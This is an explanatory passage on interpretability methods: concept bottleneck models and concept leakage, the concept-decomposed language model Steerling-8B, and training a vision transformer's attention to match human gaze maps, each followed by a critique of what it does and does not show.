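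### Concepts that carry more than their names

A *concept bottleneck model* aims to make part of a complicated network readable. One part of the network turns the input into scores for concepts that people have chosen, and another predicts the answer from those scores alone. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might be "narrow joint space" and "bone spurs", and the last step might be a simple weighted sum. A doctor can see which concepts led to a diagnosis and correct any scores that are wrong. To train the model, developers need images labeled with the concepts as well as the diagnosis.

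The weakness of this design is *leakage*, where a concept score carries information about something other than the named concept. Suppose the network diagnoses severe arthritis when 10 times the score for "narrow joint space" is above 8.5. Two patients have equally narrow joints, but one X-ray has a hospital tag that often appears on severe cases. During training, the network has learned to score such images 0.9 with the tag and 0.8 without it. Multiplying by 10 gives 9 and 8, so only the patient whose X-ray has the tag gets the diagnosis. The doctor sees a high score for a narrow joint in both cases and has no reason to suspect the tag.

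The explanation describes the arithmetic accurately, since lowering the concept score would change the diagnosis exactly as the weights imply, but it mislabels what the score measures. Rounding every score to yes or no would remove the difference between these two patients, but it would also hide real differences in how narrow their joints are. An investigator who suspects that the tag affects the score can still cover the tag and see whether the score changes.

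### A language model with built-in concepts

Madsen and colleagues, who work at Guide Labs, extended this idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B. (One of them is Julius Adebayo, who led the tests of saliency maps with random weights.) Nobody had a suitable list of concepts for such varied text, so they built an automatic system that compiled more than 33,000 and labelled the training data with them. Just before the model chooses a token, it has to express its internal state as a sum of concepts and a remainder. The score of each possible token $y$ is then

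$$\ell_y=\sum_c\phi_c(y)+\rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is the contribution of the remainder. Suppose the score for "refuse" is 4, made up of 2 from late payments, 1.5 from debt, −0.5 from steady employment and 1 from the remainder. Removing the debt concept at this point lowers the score by exactly 1.5. The remainder shows how much of the score the named concepts do not explain, and the training discourages the model from relying on it.

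Steerling-8B also learned by filling in text with missing tokens, so an investigator can blank out a word in the prompt to measure its effect. This avoids a common problem with tests that remove features, which is that the altered input is unlike anything in the model's training.

These guarantees cover specific questions about a model's output, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The sum doesn't show how the earlier layers identified debt as relevant. The names can also be incomplete, as in Madsen and colleagues' example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. They use extra training penalties to counteract such leakage, but this doesn't prove that none remains.

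The drawbacks of adding concepts seem modest so far. The concept module makes up 4% of the parameters. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That difference makes it hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the concepts. In separate experiments over a thousandfold range of computing power, the drawbacks of adding concepts did not grow with scale, and the models' concepts became easier to interpret. It is not yet known whether this continues in much larger models.

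Madsen and colleagues also argue that even a faithful post-hoc explanation can be arbitrary. Many models can be equally accurate (the Rashomon effect), and chance helps determine which one people explain. They propose fixing the list of concepts, the way of blanking out a token and the form of the sum before training, so that explanations of different models use the same terms. This makes the models easier to compare, but they can still disagree. A rejected applicant would get a true account of the model used in her case, but the reason for her rejection would still depend partly on chance.

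The design strengthens the first premise for the model's final step. It also strengthens the third, because the sum is exact for every input. For the second premise, it shows which concepts contributed to an answer but not the procedure that produced them. Choosing concepts that people recognise gives the model a human vocabulary but does not make it decide as humans do.

### Training a model to look where people look

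Some researchers try to make the model more like people. In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) started with a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and uses attention weights to combine information from them. Knights trained it on 10,000 photographs with maps of where people had looked, estimated from mouse movements. The training adjusted only the parts of the network that control attention, so that its attention map for each photograph came closer to the human one. A control network got the same training with the human maps shuffled among the photographs.

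On 5,000 new photographs, the trained network's maps matched the human ones better than the control's did on all five measures. People's attention was denser on small objects than on large ones, by 0.030 on Knights's scale. The original network's attention was slightly denser on large objects, with a difference of −0.007, but after training the difference was +0.009. The network named objects as accurately as before. The method failed on an older convolutional network, whose maps became less like people's and whose accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%.

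Knights answers the objection that the vision transformer only learned to imitate human maps by saying that nobody trained it specifically to prefer small objects. But the human maps contain that preference, so a network could pick it up by learning to reproduce them. The shuffled control shows that the network learned something about where people look in particular pictures, but it doesn't show that the network uses what is there as people do.

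The training goal is another reason for doubt. The network had to match the human maps while keeping the internal summary it uses to name objects close to the original network's. The training in Knights therefore rewarded the network for changing its map while preserving the basis of its answers. The unchanged accuracy matters to anyone who wants to use the network, but it is not evidence that the network now recognises objects in a more human way.

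This training targets the last of the four premises, that the model decides as humans do, but the improvement it shows is in the heatmaps. A researcher could test whether the network's decisions also became more human by hiding the parts of each picture that people looked at and checking whether its answers now change more as people's do. She could also measure whether its error consistency with people has risen. If neither had changed, the network would have learned to produce more human heatmaps without deciding more as humans do.
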